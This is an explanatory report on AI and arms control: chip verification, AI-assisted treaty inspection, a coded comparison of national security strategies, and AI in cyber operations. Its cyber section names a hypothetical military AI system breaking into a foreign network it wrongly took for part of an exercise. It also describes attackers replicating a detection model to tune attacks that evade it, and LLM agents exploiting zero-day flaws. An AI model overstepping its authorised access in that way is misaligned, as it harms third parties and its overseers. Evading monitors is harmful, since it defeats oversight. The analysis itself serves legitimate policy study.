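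The US Chip Security Act, a bill that was before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip (2026)*, an expert comment on Wired-Gov. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China. The same checks could also help two governments confirm each other's declarations, but only if both trusted the chips, and China has little reason to trust an American tracking device.

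In the 2025 Monitor, Reuter and colleagues dispute that states are in an AI arms race. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) analyse 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, an article closely based on their Monitor chapter. They prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race". States in an arms race compete for security, and one side's gain is the other's loss, but the governments in these strategy papers also pursue growth and status, rely on networks of companies and universities, and sometimes expect to gain from cooperation. The researchers worry that talk of an arms race favours speed over safety and leaves little room for optimism about, for example, controls on autonomous weapons. They recommend international standards and regulation to soften the rivalry.

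The advice on language is sensible, but the evidence may be dated. The article cites strategy papers from 2017 to 2021, which show how governments imagined the race before the United States introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the American state and industry have moved closer together since 2025. Reinhold describes a harsher contest over the supply chain, with maintenance restrictions and kill switches, than one would expect from the strategies alone.

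### Limits on uses, and the problem of secrets

States could restrict particular uses of AI instead of limiting hardware. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that agreements on specific cases may be possible. They conclude from earlier bans that success depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value, and on whether political conditions allow states to agree and comply. Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping addressed one specific use in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

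That statement addresses a much greater danger than a training threshold does, and it required no agreement on chips. But neither government can verify that the other is complying. A promise about software inside a nuclear command system would be credible only if the other side could inspect the system, and no nuclear power is likely to allow that.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring close enough to detect cheating can also reveal information that helps the other side in a war. States won't agree to arms control if no level of access would detect cheating without revealing such information. Data centres are a difficult case, because an inspector who can distinguish a targeting model from a weather model has learned something about the targeting model. Companies would also fear that inspections would expose their trade secrets.

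The nuclear test ban suggests a partial solution. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. *War on the Rocks* points out that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not calculations by technical experts. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections created opportunities for espionage as well as providing assurance, so the treaty signed that year banned all tests except those underground. An AI agreement could similarly start with very large computing clusters, which satellites can help to find, and exclude smaller systems. This would be useful if the main danger came from the largest models, but it would do little about cheap autonomous drones.

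### AI as a tool for inspectors

AI may also help verify agreements on other weapons. Fabian Unruh and Göttsche wrote the 2025 Monitor's chapter on this, whose German title translates as "Examples of AI applications in monitoring and verification contexts". PRIF mentions ceasefire agreements as one application. The Friedensgutachten, citing Unruh and Göttsche, reports that monitors of ceasefires and peace missions have already used some early systems. The idea predates the Monitor. A PRIF bibliography lists a 2010 article on machine learning for monitoring the nuclear test ban and a 2018 study that used neural networks to infer whether nuclear facilities were operating.

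Inspectors, like armies, are drawn to AI because sensors produce more data than people can examine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, runs more than 1,300 surveillance cameras. Its *Emerging Technologies Workshop Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* describes AI as already helping staff to review footage and analyse safeguards data. According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, the agency also uses AI to search satellite images and scientific publications for undeclared activities.

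False alarms limit what such tools can do. If each of the 1,300 cameras took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce 187,200 pictures a day. Software that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would give staff about 187 false alarms to check daily. That is far better than looking at every picture, but a stricter filter could discard one that mattered, much as the micro-decisions in targeting software can hide evidence from an officer. Real violations are also rare, so developers have few examples for training the software. The Oak Ridge text also mentions the need for large, unbiased datasets and the risk of fabricated information, including manipulated satellite images.

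It is also uncertain whether states would trust the tool. A government accused of cheating will want to know why, but according to the Friedensgutachten, methods for explaining an AI system's assessment exist for only a few areas. Software that directs an inspector to a suspicious photograph is easier to defend, because both sides can look at the photograph. Sharing the software might build confidence, but it would also let a cheating state practise evading it.

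The Friedensgutachten therefore recommends that Germany promote the acceptance of AI in verification, and suggests a workshop to begin a systematic study of the possibilities and problems. It also recommends that Germany consider AI for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and contribute technical proposals and practical exercises. A workshop is a small step, and the IAEA has already examined some of the nuclear questions. Germany could add more by inviting technicians from countries that expect to be inspected and letting them try to fool the software.

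## Cyber capabilities and AI in national security strategies

A government's willingness to accept limits on military AI, or to let inspectors in, depends partly on what it wants the technology for. Many governments publish a national security strategy, a top-level document that describes the threats they see and how they plan to respond. In the CNTR Monitor's *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies* (2024), Korkusuz, Reinhold, Schörnig and Suckau compare 19 of these documents from 12 countries to find out which technologies governments consider important, which they overlook, and where a country might find "like-minded" partners.

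### Emerging and disruptive technologies

Military planners often speak of "emerging and disruptive technologies" but disagree on which ones qualify. The European Defence Agency lists six and NATO lists nine. Both lists include AI, quantum technology and autonomous systems, but only NATO's includes biotechnology and human enhancement. A technology is disruptive if it could significantly change how armies fight, and thereby the regional or global balance of power. The agency's time frame for this change is one or two generations.

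The four authors consider uncertainty essential to the idea. Planners tend to use the label for technologies that are immature or untested in war, so the expected effect is often speculation. Even a technology that works will change the balance only if armed forces adapt their doctrine to it. But governments can start a programme merely because they fear a weapon could prove disruptive, and they also buy advanced weapons for prestige. A rival may respond to the spending whether or not the weapon works.

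Beyond this label, the comparison includes better versions of existing weapons, such as tanks with more range and armour, to give a fuller picture of what governments prefer.

### How the authors coded the strategies

Coding a text means assigning each relevant passage to a category on a fixed list. The team drew up its list from what it already knew about the field, then extended it over several rounds of test coding. The final list has 18 categories and 159 subcategories. The "Computing" category, for example, includes cyber defence, offensive cyber tools, AI, data science and high-performance computing.

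The team wanted a diverse sample but needed each strategy to be in English or another language it could code, and gives this as the reason for leaving out China. This is a large gap because much of the debate about chips and AI concerns China. The chapter still claims that reservations about military use are much less pronounced there than among Western AI programmers, some of whom refused to work on Google's contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven. That may be true, but the 19 documents could not show it. Schmid and colleagues later filled part of the gap by including Chinese papers in their study of the "innovation race".

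All 12 countries mention computing, communication, and "advanced conventional capabilities and protection", a broad category that runs from ammunition to intelligence work. All except Japan mention quantum technology. The authors find this surprising, since most military uses of quantum technology have reached proof of concept at best. Only South Korea mentions human enhancement, which includes exoskeletons and performance-enhancing drugs. Germany names the fewest of the 18 categories, with 5, followed by Belgium with 7. South Korea names 17.

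Cyber defence accounts for 20.75 percent of the mentions in the computing category, AI for 17.61 percent and offensive cyber for 15.72 percent. The chapter doesn't give the counts, but all seven percentages in this category fit a total of 159 mentions (also the number of subcategories, apparently by coincidence). That would mean 33 mentions of cyber defence, 28 of AI and 25 of offensive cyber. A difference of eight mentions across 19 documents is too small to rank the three with much confidence.

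The same calculation gives 29 coded mentions for Belgium, 56 for Poland and 79 for South Korea, the three countries with a published full breakdown. Five of Poland's 13 categories and three of South Korea's 17 were mentioned only once. A government that writes more about technology will touch on more categories, and some countries also had more chances to do so, since the British, American and Spanish scores each come from two strategies and Germany's comes from one.

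The CNTR Monitor argues that the more technologies a government mentions, the more likely it is to reorganise its military around them. Spain and France make this doubtful. Spain names 15 categories, partly because its government defines security broadly and cares about solar power and energy storage. France names only 11, although it has nuclear weapons and wants forces that can both defend its borders and intervene far away.

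### Threats, goals and secrets

A national security strategy may mention a technology because the government wants it or because the government fears it. The English version of the chapter describes it as significant if a strategy treats a technology as "relevant and worth pursuing". The corresponding sentence in CNTR's German edition adds a third possibility, that the government finds the technology threatening. The German wording fits the evidence better, but the published counts do not separate technologies a government wants from those it fears.

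The difference between mentioning a technology as a threat and as a capability matters most for offensive cyber capabilities, meaning tools and units for breaking into, disrupting or damaging another party's computers. The CNTR Monitor calls the open interest in them "alarming" because it feeds fears of surprise attack and of a cyber arms race. But some of the 25 mentions probably express fear of other countries' attacks. The Dutch government, for instance, is especially concerned about attacks on the country's population and economy. Offensive cyber is the most frequent subcategory in Belgium's strategy, where it appears both as a threat and as a capability. France is more clearly interested in offensive options for itself, and Poland lists offensive instruments among the technologies that matter for its national interests.

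The concern has a basis, though the figure of 15.72 percent overstates it by an unknown amount. It is also debatable whether the openness is the alarming part. A rival that reads that France wants offensive cyber tools cannot see how many it has and may assume the worst, but it would probably have suspected France of wanting them anyway. A government that admits to having offensive cyber units can also at least discuss rules for using them. Public strategies leave out secret plans, so the countries that say least about offensive cyber are not necessarily the least active.

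The strategies mention AI often, but the authors call it a "buzzword" that remains vague about specific uses. Half of the references to quantum technologies are similarly generic. The references to data science are more concrete, because governments at least say they want to find patterns in large amounts of data. The type of document partly explains the vagueness. The British government gives examples of digital technologies at only one point in its two strategies, but it has separate papers on defence and military technology. Still, a diplomat who reads only that a country wants "AI" can't tell whether it means software for ordering spare parts or for choosing targets, which would need very different rules.

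Omissions are even harder to interpret. Only seven countries mention uncrewed systems and robots in their strategies. The United States is not among them, although it has flown armed drones for more than two decades. The CNTR Monitor suggests that most governments either wrote their strategies before the war in Ukraine showed how important drones would be, or no longer regard remote-controlled drones as new. The second explanation seems more likely for the United States. Under either explanation, a zero in the table is weak evidence of what a country's armed forces own.

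### Which countries resemble each other

The authors report that the United States' priorities are similar to those of the United Kingdom, Russia and, to their surprise, Spain, and least similar to Germany's. They find Germany closest to Belgium, followed by South Korea and Pakistan. They don't say how they measured similarity, but they publish a table of the categories each country mentions, so readers can count the agreements. Two countries agree on a category if both mention it or both leave it out.

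| Pair | Both mention | Both omit | Agreement out of 18 | Similar, according to the authors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 13 | 2 | 15 | Yes |
| United States and Spain | 13 | 2 | 15 | Yes |
| United States and Russia | 12 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| United States and Germany | 5 | 4 | 9 | No, least similar |
| Germany and Belgium | 5 | 11 | 16 | Yes |
| Germany and Pakistan | 4 | 9 | 13 | Yes |
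| Germany and the Netherlands | 5 | 8 | 13 | Not mentioned |
| Germany and South Korea | 5 | 1 | 6 | Yes |

The claims about the United States are correct, but the one about Germany and South Korea is not. The two countries agree on only six categories, which is Germany's lowest agreement with any of the other 11 countries. Agreement is still low without shared omissions, since both countries mention only 5 of the 17 categories that at least one of them mentions. Counting shared omissions, South Korea is much closer to the United Kingdom and Spain, with 16 agreements each.

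The German edition makes the same claim, so the translator didn't introduce it. Perhaps the comparison used the share of each strategy devoted to each category, in which case Germany and South Korea could look alike because both governments write a lot about computing. The chapter doesn't include the German breakdown, so readers can't use it to check this. Germany's resemblance to Belgium is also weaker than it looks, because neither country mentions 11 of the 16 categories on which they match.

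The United States and Russia agree on as many categories as the United States and Britain do, yet Russia is not a plausible partner for Washington. This is a problem for using the comparison to find like-minded partners, since rivals often want the same technologies because they are competing with each other. The paper is on firmer ground in concluding that the NATO members in the sample are not a bloc with shared technological preferences. It attributes their differences to perceived threats, each country's international position and its historical enthusiasm for technology.

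The 2024 comparison left changes over time to later studies. Neither PRIF nor PEASEC describes the results of the new comparison in the 2025 Monitor. That comparison can't have included the American strategy published a month later, in December 2025. Acton, Brechenmacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, call that strategy a "stunning departure" from earlier ones. The 2024 comparison used the American strategies of 2017 and 2022, so its account of American priorities may already be out of date.

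German thinking about dependence has also changed. In 2023 the German government worried about relying on others for computer chips and about Chinese dominance in 5G mobile networks. The Friedensgutachten (2026) advises Germany and Europe to depend less on the United States as well as China by building up their own AI skills, computing resources and supply chains.

### AI in cyber operations

Reinhold's chapter in the 2024 CNTR Monitor has only two sentences on AI in cyberspace. He writes that defenders can use AI to spot unusual data traffic, detect malicious software and trigger countermeasures automatically. Attackers can use it to generate new malicious software from databases of known security flaws, or to tailor malicious software to a chosen target. On attackers, he cites a 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. A zero-day is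 a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so the title suggests a more worrying ability than Reinhold describes.

In *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Reinhold and Reuter (2022) date the change in government thinking to the discovery of Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel developed to sabotage an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant. It secretly altered settings in the plant's control system, proving that software could cause physical destruction from a distance. Such attacks have remained rare. Most of the known operations that Reinhold and Reuter review were for spying or political influence, or affected only minor systems, and in wars cyber units mainly helped gather information.

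Preparation for cyberattacks has spread faster than the attacks themselves. In 2018 the United States adopted a strategy of "defend forward", which keeps its cyber forces constantly active inside potential adversaries' networks to get early warning and keep those adversaries too busy to attack. Reinhold and Reuter expected other states to copy the strategy, and warned that the hidden access points it requires would make everyone's computers less secure. Stockpiling software vulnerabilities also weakens security. The US National Security Agency had kept a vulnerability called EternalBlue secret, and two attacks that exploited it, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused massive damage in 2017.

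"Defend forward" also shows why cyber defence is difficult to separate from offensive cyber when coding a strategy. A government can describe an intrusion into a foreign network as defence, but the foreign government will see it as an attack.

Reinhold and Reuter expected AI to become part of cyber weapons because the number of connected devices and the amount of data keep growing, while defenders have almost no time to react. Many attack tools also consist of exchangeable modules, so a developer can add an AI component without rebuilding the rest. Software could end up fighting other software with no human involved. SIPRI now calls AI "the defining variable in cybersecurity", because it helps attackers find flaws and evade detection and helps defenders monitor their networks.

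The 2022 chapter is most original on attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack. Investigators have to rely on digital traces that an attacker can copy or fake, and false traces may mislead an AI system that evaluates them. An attacker who obtains the model and its training data can build a replica of the system, test in advance how it will respond to an attack, and adjust the attack until the system fails to detect it or attributes it to someone else. Reinhold and Reuter also worry that a government on the brink of war might be unable to explain to its opponent why its software had acted.

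Reinhold and Reuter's discussion of attribution concentrates on finding the right culprit, but even correct attribution might not calm a crisis. Suppose a military's AI system broke into a foreign network during an exercise because it mistook the network for part of the test. The victim could trace the intrusion to the right government and still wrongly believe that someone there had meant to attack. The government would then have to persuade an adversary that the break-in was an accident. Records of the system's behaviour might help, but a military cyber command would have little time to study them and strong reasons to keep them secret.

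### Arms control for code

According to the strategy comparison, dual use will probably make agreement harder, because a limit on a military technology would often restrict civilian industry too. Governments also judge the military use of civilian research differently depending on who does it. In its 2022 strategy, the United States accused China of using civilian research for military purposes, but the strategies of Japan, Pakistan, South Korea and Russia all recommend that the military benefit from civilian knowledge. The issue is also disputed in Germany, where many universities have civil clauses that commit them to civilian research. The Friedensgutachten opposes both banning these clauses and obliging universities to work with the armed forces.

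The CNTR Monitor comparison ends with some hope. It argues that dual use alone doesn't rule out control, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has strict verification even though many chemicals have lawful uses. It concedes that the convention was able to build on an old revulsion against poison, and that no such revulsion exists for most new technologies. It also points to early efforts on cyber arms control, to rules for powerful hardware, and to REAIM, a conference on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea initiated.

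Reinhold and Reuter explain a second difference between chemical weapons and software. Inspectors can weigh a chemical, but software that anyone can copy gives them little to measure. Often only the declared purpose distinguishes a civilian program from a military one. A treaty could borrow the general purpose criterion from the chemical weapons ban, but inspectors would have much less evidence for checking compliance.

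Reinhold and Reuter ask whether states could regulate trade in training data instead. The conference volume *Science Peace Security '19* (Reuter, Altmann and colleagues, 2019) includes a proposal by Matthias Schulze for a trading scheme, modelled on emissions trading, for the undisclosed software flaws used to make cyber weapons. It also includes Reinhold's paper "Counting Cyber Weapons".

AI might help to track the spread of cyber weapons. Attackers nearly always modify code before reusing it, so a search for exact copies of a known weapon will miss most reused versions. A trained model can estimate how closely new code resembles older code. It could also recognise the habits of a particular group of attackers, because military units develop their own tools over years and reuse parts of them.

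Reinhold and Reuter see a use for the opacity of AI. States resist inspections that would reveal their secrets, so an inspector could feed software into a sealed AI system that outputs only whether the software is a weapon. A digital seal, a number calculated from the system's contents, would immediately show whether anyone had tampered with the system.

The seal proves that the system is unchanged, but not that its answers are right. To accept those answers, both sides would want to examine the model and its training data beforehand. But according to Reinhold and Reuter, an attacker can use that knowledge to build a replica and practise attacks on it. A neutral organisation could keep the model secret from both sides, but both sides would then have to trust its answers without being able to test them fully.
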